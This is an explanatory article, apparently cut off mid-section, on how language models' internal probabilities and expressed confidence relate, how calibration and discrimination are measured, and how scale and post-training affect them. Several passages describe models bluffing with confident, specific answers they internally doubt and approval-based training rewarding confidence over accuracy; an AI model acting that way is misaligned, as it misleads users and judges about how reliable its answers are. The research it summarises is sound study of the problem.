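# Internal calibration and expressed confidence in language models as they scale

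## What it means for a language model to know that it may be wrong

A language model is a program that reads a piece of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT are language models with further training, and some of their fluent answers are false. The probabilities inside the model can help warn a user of a false answer, because they carry some information about how likely the answer is to be right. The text can also signal doubt, with a percentage, a word such as "probably" or a refusal to answer. These two signals can disagree, as when a model computes a modest probability for an answer but states it as fact. Much of the research on confidence in language models examines how often this happens, why, and whether it gets better or worse as models grow.

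### How training produces an assistant

Developers build an assistant in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they give the model the beginning of a passage, and it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. They then adjust its parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually followed. Repeating this across a large part of the internet produces a base model, which only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example from the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The model continues "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, followed by text about governors, stray dates and calendar trivia.

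A language model that assigns 90% probability to continuations that occur 60% of the time predicts text less accurately than one that assigns them 60%. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the gap between assigned probabilities and actual frequencies should be small at the end of pretraining. They also argue that a model with accurate probabilities can still make errors. By their analysis, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the base model should get at least a fifth of birthday facts wrong.

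Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn the base model into an assistant. Lambert divides it into three methods. Instruction tuning continues next-token training on examples of good answers to questions. Preference tuning rewards the answers that people like better. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains the model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and rewards correct answers.

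Preference tuning is the main form of approval-based training, which rewards outputs that a human judge, or a model of that judge, prefers. In the standard recipe, people compare answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. The assistant generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. None of these steps requires a list of correct answers. Judges mostly prefer correct answers when they can check them. When they can't check, training rewards answers that look right, and expressing confidence can make an answer look right. Lambert describes preference tuning as largely a matter of style and calls its reward signal "at best a proxy objective".

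Checking a model's answers against an answer key doesn't show whether the model knows that it may be wrong. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess can therefore raise the score but never lower it, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that says "I don't know" when it is unsure.

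### Internal and expressed confidence

Internal confidence is the probability of being right that an observer can estimate from a model's output probabilities, repeated samples, or hidden states, which are the lists of numbers the model computes on the way to each token. The simplest measure is token probability. In a multiple-choice question, the model's probability for the letter B is its confidence in option B. Confidence in a free-form answer is harder to measure because the probability is split among different wordings. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" split the probability even though they are the same answer, as Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic noted in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022).

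They got round this by asking the model to judge its own answer. They sampled an answer from the model, showed it to the model again as a proposed answer, and offered two options, (A) true and (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the first option. They also trained a related estimate, P(IK), short for "I know", which depends on the question alone. For each training question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share of correct ones as the target, so a question with 20 correct answers had a target of two thirds.

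Measuring agreement among samples needs no special prompt. The researcher asks the model the same question many times with some randomness in its sampling, groups the answers by meaning, and takes the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. If these shares match how often the answers are correct, the model has semantic calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models are remarkably well calibrated in this sense. The remaining method is a hidden-state probe, a small separate model trained on examples to predict from the hidden states whether the answer will be right.

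These readings can give different numbers for the same answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions. They kept each answer fixed and measured its token probability after different prompts. The mean score was 0.149 when the answers followed a bare question and 0.732 when they followed the prompt that had originally produced them. A claim that a model put 60% on an answer therefore means little unless it specifies how that number was measured.

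Expressed confidence is the degree of certainty a reader can infer from the model's text. Its plainest form is a number, such as "90%", that the model gives when asked, but it can also be a phrase. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) had models choose among ten classes that ranged from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Researchers call both forms verbalized confidence.

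Most of the confidence that users see models express is unprompted. Hedges such as "I think" lower expressed confidence, and abstentions such as "I don't know" or "the context is insufficient" express the least. Tone and precision raise it. Kalai and colleagues observe that bluffs are often specific, giving "September 30" where "Sometime in autumn" would have been safer. None of these signals corresponds to a fixed probability. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, collected models' expressions of confidence in seven languages. They argue that people's understanding of such expressions is fuzzy and differs between languages, so a single percentage per phrase is not enough.

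### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency. A calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers that it holds at 70%, on 90% of those that it holds at 90%, and so on. The usual measure of the shortfall is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts N answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the distance between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the distances, with each bin b weighted by the number of answers in it, n_b:

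ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

A calibration error of zero is perfect. Discrimination is a separate property: whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A signal no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better.

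Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 70 right. Model A assigns 70% confidence to every answer. Model B assigns 90% to 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 40% to the other 40, of which 16 are right. Model C gives the same answers as Model B and sorts them into the same two groups, but assigns 99% to the first group and 95% to the second.

| | Confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
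|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% on all 100 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Model B | 90% on 60, 40% on 40 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Model C | 99% on 60, 95% on 40 | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.28 |

The AUROC of Models B and C is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half. Of the 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs, the right answer has the higher confidence in 54 × 24 = 1,296, and 708 are ties, so the AUROC is (1,296 + 354) / 2,100, or about 0.79. Model C's ECE is 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.55, or about 0.27.

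Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help tell a good answer from a bad one. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also warns of this possibility. Model C gives every answer high confidence, averaging about 97%, and 24 of its 30 mistakes carry a confidence of 95%. Its Brier score is worse than Model A's, yet it ranks its answers exactly as well as Model B does. Anyone with a record of which past answers were right could recover Model B in full by translating 99% into 90% and 95% into 40%. A person without such a record would read both 99% and 95% as certainty. If Model C used words instead of numbers, it might well use "I'm confident" for both groups, and its AUROC would then fall to 0.5.

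Engineers routinely make this kind of translation for token probabilities. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, and a constant above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. Kumaran and colleagues needed a constant of 4.1 for OpenAI's GPT-4o on four-option factual questions, which gave an ECE of 0.046. The AUROC was 0.90, and rescaling barely affects it because it depends on how the answers rank by confidence. So GPT-4o's raw probabilities, like Model C's, were badly inflated but still informative.

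ECE alone can hide real differences between signals. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared verbalized confidence, an internal signal and agreement among samples, and found ECEs of 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, too close to tell apart. But the signals differed in resolution, the part of the Brier score that reflects how well a signal separates answers likely to be correct from those that are unlikely to be. Agreement among samples had more than twice the resolution of verbalized confidence. The three signals did not cover exactly the same questions, so the sizes of these differences are approximate.

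A larger model can have a lower ECE than a smaller one even if its confidence is no more informative. For example, a model that assigns 95% confidence to every answer has an ECE of 0.25 if it is right 70% of the time, and an ECE of 0 if it is right 95% of the time. The ECE falls only because accuracy has risen to match the confidence.

### Three senses of "knowing"

In the weakest sense, a model knows that it may be wrong if its internal states contain information about how likely it is to be wrong. Miao and Ungar (2026) found such information in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They had a base model with about 7 billion parameters answer questions, with no mention of confidence, and trained a probe to find a direction in its hidden states, meaning a fixed weighted sum of their values. One direction tracked how often the model answered a question correctly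 over repeated attempts, with a correlation of 0.80. Verbalized confidence lay along a different direction, almost at right angles to the first. Miao and Ungar conclude that overconfidence is a failure to read out a signal already present in the model.

A probe may be detecting only that a question is hard for every model, and nothing about this model in particular, a worry that Kadavath and colleagues had already raised. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this by predicting one model's errors from another model's hidden states. On ordinary test sets, the other model's states generally predicted the errors about as well as the model's own. A model's own states had a clear advantage, of about 5%, only on factual questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They had no such advantage in mathematics. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports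 a stronger result, that when both models saw the answers, Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's errors better than Llama3-70B did itself.

These results are evidence against any strong notion of privileged self-knowledge. They matter less in practice, because a warning that a question is hard helps the user even if another model could have given it.

In a stronger sense, a model knows that it may be wrong only if it uses that information. Kumaran and colleagues added an option to abstain to their factual questions, and GPT-4o took it 56.6% of the time. Its earlier internal confidence predicted these abstentions far better than question difficulty did, and it was equally likely to answer or abstain when that confidence was about 77%. The team then changed the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They computed the difference between its hidden states on high-confidence and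 low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference as the model ran. The model abstained 66.5% of the time under the strongest shift towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time under the strongest shift towards high confidence. This is good causal evidence that confidence can drive behaviour, but the prompt explicitly offered abstention and urged caution, which ordinary users seldom do.

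A model can also have information that a question is unanswerable and still answer it. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions. They measured the margin between each model's strongest tendency to begin an answer and its strongest tendency to begin an abstention, just before the first word. This margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones. The components that promote an answer act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstention act later and often too weakly to reverse the outcome. Nguyen and colleagues call this a failure of control rather than of knowledge.

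In the most demanding sense, a model knows that it may be wrong if it has a belief to that effect that it could report. Researchers can elicit a person's degree of belief by paying for accurate forecasts, but payment gives a language model no evident incentive. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) therefore propose examining the model's internal representations. They consider a representation belief-like to the extent that it is accurate on matters where the model ought to be right, coherent across logically related sentences, uniform across subjects, and used when the model produces its output. Probes have performed poorly on coherence. One that scored above 80% on common facts dropped to between 40% and 60% after Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

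For a model to report a belief, its statement must also come from its internal representation of that belief. A correct "I don't know" does not show that it did. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a model that could distinguish entities it knew about from those it did not, and treats this as an example of how separate circuits can produce answers to questions about a model's knowledge without introspection on its activations.

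### The argument in five premises

The worry about scale and approval requires only the weakest sense of knowing, in which the information that the model may be wrong is present in the model. It does not require the model to introspect or hold beliefs.

1. Larger pretrained models have probabilities that track correctness better.
2. Post-training leaves that information in the model.
3. Post-trained models express high confidence whether they are right or wrong.
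4. The confidence gap, the difference between what a model's internal confidence and its expressed confidence reveal about its errors, grows with scale.
5. Approval-based training rewards the expression of confidence and not the information behind it.

The conclusion is that a more capable model's assurance tells its judge less, and that further training on approval will not correct this.

The first premise comes from Kadavath and colleagues, who worked with models of up to 52 billion parameters. The second requires only that a model's probabilities still rank right answers above wrong ones after post-training, as Model C's do. The probabilities don't have to stay calibrated.

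There is plenty of evidence on the third premise, but it is mixed. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared 30 models and found that stated confidence had a higher ECE in instruction-tuned models (0.287) than in base models (0.191). But Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning consistently improved the calibration of stated confidence on multiple-choice questions, while internal calibration got worse.

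The fourth premise does not follow from the ones before it. Internal confidence may become more informative as models grow while expressed confidence improves just as fast, leaving the gap unchanged. Even a growing gap would not be enough to establish the conclusion. Suppose that the AUROC of a model's internal confidence rises from 0.7 to 0.9 with scale while that of its expressed confidence stays at 0.6. The judge then gets a smaller share of the information available in the model's internals, but no less information than before. The judge would learn less from the model's assurance in absolute terms only if the AUROC of its expressed confidence fell.

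The fifth premise, about approval, depends on what judges prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a reward model that inherits annotators' frequent preference for confident, fluent answers over hedged ones. The premise is most plausible when judges cannot check the answer, because a judge who spots a confident mistake can mark it down. It also leaves open whether rewarding accurate confidence would work better, which depends largely on the second premise. If post-training has kept the information, a different reward could teach the model to express it, but if that information has been destroyed, a calibrated model could do no better than Model A.

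## Whether larger pretrained models give better-calibrated probabilities

The first premise comes from experiments in which Kadavath and colleagues compared four pretrained models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. The models shared an architecture and training set-up, and each trained on 850 billion tokens of text, so they differed mainly in size. This makes the comparison a cleaner test of scale than many later ones, in which the small and large models come from different developers.

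### Multiple-choice questions

The team began with multiple-choice questions, which can be answered with a single letter. Each prompt gave a question, listed the options as (A), (B), (C) and so on, and ended with "Answer:". The questions came from BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tests; MMLU, which covers academic subjects; and three other sets on logic, long reading passages and popular misconceptions.

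Calibration improved with size in almost all cases, and the 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated on most of the material, even the logic questions, which were hard for it, and TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions. Calibration also improved when the prompt contained five solved examples instead of none. Larger models were also more accurate, but this does not explain their better calibration in any simple way, because Kadavath and colleagues saw no link between accuracy and calibration across the BIG-Bench tasks.

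The result depended heavily on the format. Calibration was worse in BIG-Bench's default layout, where the options have no letters and the model has to write out its choice in full. Replacing the last option of each MMLU question with "none of the above" was a smaller change but did more harm, even though most of the questions remained answerable. Accuracy fell sharply, and the probabilities for the new option were badly calibrated because even the largest model chose it too rarely. Including twenty solved examples in the prompt did not help.

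When a model is given a list of concrete options and one of them is always right, it only has to weigh them against each other. To choose "none of the above", it has to judge each option on its own and reject them all. This failure therefore matters for users' open questions, which require something closer to the second ability because the right answer may not be among those the model is considering.

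### Asking a model about its own answers

The team used P(True) to test that ability. They first tried the true-or-false format on answers people had written, pairing the correct option of each BIG-Bench question with a random wrong one. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated here, except at the extremes, where it was overconfident.

They then compared P(True), the probability the model gave to "true" for each of its own sampled answers, with whether the answer was correct. They did this for trivia questions (TriviaQA), arithmetic, the missing last word of a passage (LAMBADA), school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and short computer programs (HumanEval).

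A model has more trouble catching its own mistakes than random wrong options, because it only produces mistakes to which it already gives some probability. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically lay near 50%. In arithmetic, it was above 50% for almost every answer, right or wrong, though right answers still tended to get higher values. Adding twenty judged examples to the prompt mainly corrected the calibration and did less for the AUROC, which measures how well P(True) separates right answers from wrong ones. The effect was roughly like giving Model C from the previous section a record of its past answers.

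Kadavath and colleagues improved the results further by showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking it to judge one of them. If the samples for a question about the third US president include Jefferson twice and Monroe, Adams and Washington once each, the model can compare "James Monroe" with the other answers. This helped a lot with short answers and less with programs and worked mathematics.

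Larger models were better at evaluating their own answers in almost every test. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were correct more often than answers in general, and the difference grew with model size. In one experiment, models of each size judged answers from models of every size. Answers from small models were the easiest to judge, whichever model did the judging, presumably because small models make cruder mistakes. A large model therefore has a harder task than a small one when judging its own answers, but large models still distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones better than small models did.

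Scale looks less beneficial when measured by Brier score, because the smallest models got almost every mathematics and programming problem wrong. They could therefore get an excellent score simply by giving every answer a P(True) close to zero.

### Predicting success from the question alone

P(IK), the estimate that depends on the question alone, requires extra training, unlike P(True). The researchers add a value head, a small extra output that turns the hidden state at the question's last token into a probability. They train the head and the rest of the model together on the 30 marked answers to each question, labeling each correct answer "I know" and each wrong one "I don't know". The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual label, so the average penalty for a question is lowest when the output equals the share of its 30 answers that are correct.

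The main question was whether this ability carries over to new kinds of task. One version of the 52-billion-parameter model was trained on trivia alone, and another on trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python programming. This training did not include GSM8K for either version, so the GSM8K row tests both on unfamiliar problems.

| Test | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia only | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
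|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, the model ranked arithmetic questions very well by whether it could answer them (AUROC 0.928), but the probabilities it gave were inaccurate, so its Brier score was more than four times that of the model trained on arithmetic. On LAMBADA it gave a low P(IK) to nearly every passage and did worse than a constant guess of 50%, which would get a Brier score of 0.25. Most of the errors on new tasks were also due to underconfidence. Broader training improved the results on GSM8K but shifted the model from underconfidence to overconfidence.

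When trained on trivia alone, larger models generally transferred better, with higher AUROC on arithmetic, LAMBADA and programming. P(IK) also responded sensibly to information in the prompt, although the training had used questions without added context. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt began with a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

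To test how much P(IK) depended on the particular model, the team compared two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining data. Each model's average P(IK) was about 0.46 to 0.48 on the trivia questions that only it got right, and about 0.41 on those that only the other got right. This small difference fits the modest advantage that Ashuach and colleagues later found for a model's own hidden states. P(IK) seems to measure mostly how hard a question is for models in general.

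### Why next-token training should produce calibration

Pretraining does not reward a model for knowing how often it is right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple, offers an explanation for why calibration appears anyway. The paper concerns semantic calibration, in which the model's confidence is the share of its sampled answers that agree in meaning.

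Suppose that a base model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. A simple adjustment would lower its pretraining loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual text. Whenever the model's confidence is 70%, the adjustment multiplies the probability of every wording of the top answer by about 0.64, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. This lowers its confidence to 60% and its average loss on these questions by about 0.023. Pretraining consists of finding changes that lower this loss, so it would be surprising if a model still had such an easily corrected flaw at the end of training.

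To state this exactly, write p(z | x) for the probability that the model answers question x with the text z. A function B sorts texts by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" land in the same class. Let k* be the class with the highest total probability, and let c(x) be that total, the model's semantic confidence. An adjustment τ gives each level of confidence a number between −1 and 1 and changes the model to

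p_τ(z | x) ∝ p(z | x) × exp(τ(c(x))) if z is in class k*, and p_τ(z | x) ∝ p(z | x) otherwise.

The theorem is that two conditions are equivalent for every model, every way of sorting answers and every distribution of questions x with correct answers y:

- P(y is in k* | c(x) = c) = c for every confidence c that occurs, so the model is perfectly calibrated.
- E[−log p(y | x)] ≤ E[−log p_τ(y | x)] for every adjustment τ, so no adjustment of this kind lowers the loss.

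On questions where the confidence is c and the accuracy is a, an adjustment of size τ changes the average loss by log(1 − c + c·e^τ) − a·τ. This curve bends upwards everywhere and its slope at τ = 0 is c − a, so making no adjustment is best exactly when c = a. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which a model is close to calibrated if and only if its loss is close to the lowest that such adjustments can reach.

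The theorem alone does not show that any real model is calibrated. To reach that conclusion, the researchers also assume that pretraining has made every improvement the model could easily have learned. This is far weaker than assuming that the model predicts as well as possible, but earlier theoretical work gives it only partial support. The assumption must hold for the kind of question in the test as well as for the pretraining text as a whole, so they would expect miscalibration on TruthfulQA. Kadavath and colleagues had found good calibration there, but with the options listed in the prompt, which is a different task from answering freely.

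Whether the adjustment is easy to learn depends on how the model generates text. It produces one token at a time, so it can't rescale the probabilities of whole answers directly. To make a "Paris" answer less likely, it has to change the probabilities of opening words such as "It's" or "The", which could lead to Paris or somewhere else. The right multiplier for each possible next token is proportional to 1 − g + g·e^τ, where g is the probability that an answer continuing with that token will end up in class k*. The model therefore has to estimate g before it writes the first word and again at each later token.

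The theory's central claim is that a base model should be semantically calibrated on a set of questions if it can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. It has to predict the answers it would give, whether or not they are correct. This is easy for a question about the capital of France but hard for a long mathematics problem, where the model arrives at an answer only by working through the steps.

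Nakkiran and colleagues tested the condition on GSM8K. They took base models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and trained a small add-on for each to output the model's own final answers immediately. Where the add-on matched the model's answers closely, the model was well calibrated. The poor matches and high calibration errors came from runs with written-out reasoning and the smallest model. A researcher could use this test to predict calibration without knowing any correct answers.

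### Semantic calibration across model sizes

The main experiment covered base and instruction-tuned models from several families, with roughly 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The mathematics questions came from GSM8K and a set of competition-style problems, and the factual questions came from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The SimpleQA questions had been chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models. Each prompt contained five solved examples, and the model had to respond with a short phrase, a full sentence or, in mathematics, written-out reasoning. The researchers drew 50 responses per question and grouped the answers by meaning, using another language model where string matching was not enough. The model counted as right if the largest group matched the correct answer. In total there were more than 650 evaluations.

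Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models that answered directly were well calibrated in nearly all the cases they tested. Short phrases and full sentences gave similar results, as the theory predicts, since a model can predict the meaning of its answer before the exact wording is determined. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were remarkably well calibrated. Because developers seldom publish how they trained their models, the researchers used accuracy as their measure of scale, and they found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error. Instruction-tuned models were often overconfident, which the next section covers.

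This result probably differs from the 2022 one, in which calibration improved with size, because the two experiments put different demands on small models. To do well in the older test, a model has to connect the content of an answer with its letter, and the effects of layout, examples and "none of the above" show how sensitive calibration was to that kind of demand. A small model can assign sensible probabilities to answers in its own words and still handle lettered lists badly. Larger models handle the lists better, so their measured calibration improves. In the newer test, the model answers in its own words with five examples to follow, so the format causes small models much less difficulty.

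Neither team ran both tests on the same models, so this remains an inference. The small models in the newer study may also be better trained than those of 2022. But the theory fits this reading, because model size enters it only through the condition that the model can predict its own answers. Once a model meets that condition, making it larger need not improve its calibration.

### Chain-of-thought and long texts

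Base models were well calibrated on mathematics problems when they had to answer immediately, but not when they wrote out their reasoning first (chain-of-thought) on the same kinds of problems. Mathematics itself therefore did not cause the poor calibration. The conference version of *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* attributes it to the models' inability to predict their final answers before they have finished writing.

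Perhaps unexpectedly, base models with chain-of-thought were underconfident on GSM8K. Reasoning improves the accuracy of a model's most common answer faster than it removes the mistakes in its other solutions. For example, 30 of 50 solutions to a problem might end in the same number, while the other 20 contain different mistakes and end in various other numbers. The model's confidence in the most common number is then 60%, but that number is almost always right.

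This is less harmful to users than overconfidence, and agreement among samples may still rank easy problems above hard ones. But language models now often reason before answering, and the theory gives no reason to expect calibration when they do. Individual token probabilities are not a reliable substitute. *On Calibration of Modern Language Models* reports that in mathematical reasoning they can be poorly calibrated and highly saturated (stuck near 100%), and that patterns across the whole chain of reasoning give a more reliable signal. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) treats it as an open problem whether semantic calibration persists in multi-step scientific questions.

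*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) studied a related problem with long texts. A model is entropy-calibrated if the tokens in its own writing have the same average surprisal (negative log probability under the model) as the tokens in human writing. The base models in the study were not entropy-calibrated. The surprisal of their own text increased as the text got longer, because each slightly odd token became part of the context for the next one.

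Larger models were only slightly better calibrated on ordinary prose. Across four model families with up to 72 billion parameters, calibration error shrank roughly as a power of model size, with an exponent of about −0.05 on Wikipedia passages and stories and about −0.3 on programs. Cutting the error to a tenth would take ten billion times the scale with an exponent of −0.1, and a thousand times with an exponent of −1/3.

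Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to rare items. In their simplified account, a text derails when it includes a token that the language model saw only once in training. If the i-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of derailing falls with the number m of training tokens as m^(1/α − 1). For ordinary text, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0 and more data barely reduces the chance. Their programs had an α of 1.5, which gives an exponent of −1/3 and a faster decline. Kalai and colleagues' argument about birthdays that appear only once in the training text rests on the same idea, that more data always brings more things that appear only once.

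Entropy calibration compares averages over whole texts, so it can't show whether a given statement is true, and the findings on it are consistent with good calibration on short answers. They do give reason to doubt that this good calibration extends to essays or long reports.

### What grows with size

Even if small base models are already calibrated, a larger one may still improve on them, because a calibrated model's confidence can reveal very little about which of its answers are wrong. Suppose that a small model answers each hard question 50 times, and that on nearly every question its answers scatter over dozens of possibilities. Its confidence will be appropriately low throughout, but will hardly help anyone pick out the few correct answers.

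For a perfectly calibrated model with accuracy a, the relation is exact:

Brier score = a(1 − a) − Var(confidence)

Two calibrated models with the same accuracy can therefore have different Brier scores only if their confidence varies by different amounts from one answer to the next. Model B in the previous section had an accuracy of 0.7 and a confidence variance of 0.06, so its Brier score was 0.21 − 0.06 = 0.15. Model A's confidence never varied, so its Brier score was 0.21.

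Calibration error can be misleading when a model's confidence scores barely separate true statements from false ones. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, gave language models true and false statements in eight languages. They computed a confidence score from the difference between how probable each statement was after a prefix that called it true and after one that called it false. In English this score had an ECE of 0.158 and an AUROC of 0.78. In Hindi the ECE was much better, at 0.060, but the AUROC was only 0.58, which means the score barely distinguished true statements from false ones. The Hindi scores clustered near 50%, and their Brier score was 0.248, almost exactly what a constant 50% would earn.

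The first premise depends on discrimination rather than calibration, since a judge can correct inflated numbers but can't recover missing information. There is better evidence that discrimination improves with scale than that calibration does. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) measured both in 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets. Across the models, accuracy correlated at 0.83 with the AUROC of the answer's token probability. Its correlation with calibration error was −0.21, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models.

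Two newer studies report comparable figures for other kinds of model. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) tested models that answer medical questions about images, and *SELFDOUBT* (2026) scored reasoning models by the balance of hedging and checking in their written reasoning.

| Study | Smaller and larger model | AUROC, smaller | AUROC, larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | Falcon 7B and 40B | 0.52 | 0.60 |
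| Plaut and colleagues | Llama 2 7B and 70B | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Plaut and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and 70B | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Plaut and colleagues | Yi 6B and 34B | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* | Qwen family, best method | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| *SELFDOUBT* | Qwen3-4B and GPT-OSS-120B | 0.77 | 0.84 |

The larger model has a higher AUROC in every row, though the difference is negligible in the Yi family. The last row is the weakest evidence about internal confidence because its signal comes from the model's written text. It also compares models from two different developers. In the Qwen models that read medical images, calibration worsened as AUROC improved, with ECE rising from 0.125 to 0.197.

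There are exceptions. In the same medical study, the AUROC of Google's MedGemma models fell slightly with size, while their calibration improved a good deal. Srey and colleagues found that the AUROC of their score generally rose with size in two Qwen families of up to 14 billion parameters, but a smaller Gemma 4 model beat the 12-billion-parameter one. The starkest exception is in *Mind the Gap* (2025), which compared models on clinical questions and used the spread of meanings among sampled answers to measure uncertainty. Only models with at least 32 billion parameters made the top three for accuracy in any specialty, yet Llama-3.2-3B had the highest AUROC and was also among the worst calibrated. Some larger models made fewer errors but were overconfident on the ones they did make.

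A measure of uncertainty can also become less useful because a model has improved. Kadavath and colleagues tried to predict which programming problems a model could solve from how varied its answers were, without grouping together programs that did the same thing. This worked less well as the models grew, because the larger ones wrote many different programs that were all correct, so varied answers did not necessarily mean the model was uncertain.

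Most of these later figures come from post-trained models, and Srey and colleagues pooled base and instruction-tuned versions. Of the experiments discussed here, only those from 2022 measured how discrimination changes with size in pretrained models alone. They found the same direction of change as most of the later results, but their largest model had 52 billion parameters, and their tests were far easier than the ones today's models get wrong.

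Parameter count may also be the wrong measure of scale. Among the 12 open models that Plaut and colleagues tested, its correlation with AUROC was 0.58, clearly weaker than the correlation between accuracy and AUROC across the full set. They suggest that extra parameters help mainly by making a model more capable. But more capable models don't always have a higher AUROC. Mixtral 8x7B answered 69% of the questions correctly and had an AUROC of 0.62, while Llama 3 8B answered 59% correctly and had an AUROC of 0.71. The first premise is therefore best read as a tendency for more capable models to rank their own answers better, with large differences between families and little improvement from size in the accuracy of the probabilities themselves.

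## What post-training leaves of a model's knowledge of its own errors

The second premise is that after post-training, a model still has information about which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Post-training can interfere with that information in two ways. It can inflate the confidence numbers but keep their order, which turns Model B into Model C, and anyone with a record of past answers can reverse that. It can also push right and wrong answers to the same confidence, as in Model A, and then no relabelling of the numbers can separate them. ECE can rise in both cases, so a rise does not show which one has happened.

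### GPT-4 before and after

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which plots calibration for the pretrained and post-trained models on the same subset of MMLU questions. For each question, OpenAI took the model's probabilities for the options A, B, C and D, sorted them into bins, and checked how often the options in each bin were correct. The pretrained model had an ECE of 0.007, which is close to perfect. The post-trained model had an ECE of 0.074, about ten times as high. Both figures cover all four options, so they are not directly comparable with an ECE calculated only from the model's chosen answers.

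The plots show that GPT-4's probabilities became less accurate, but not whether its right answers still tended to get higher probabilities than its wrong ones. Post-training did not make the model's factual judgement worse in every respect. On TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, while the post-trained model did much better. However, OpenAI had not checked whether its post-training data contained questions from the test.

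### Undoing the change with one number

A year earlier, Kadavath and colleagues had run what they called a quick experiment on this question. They found that assistants Anthropic had made from its own base models by reinforcement learning from human feedback gave very badly calibrated probabilities. Dividing the models' logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities, by a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed calibration on three different tests.

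Dividing the logits by T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1:

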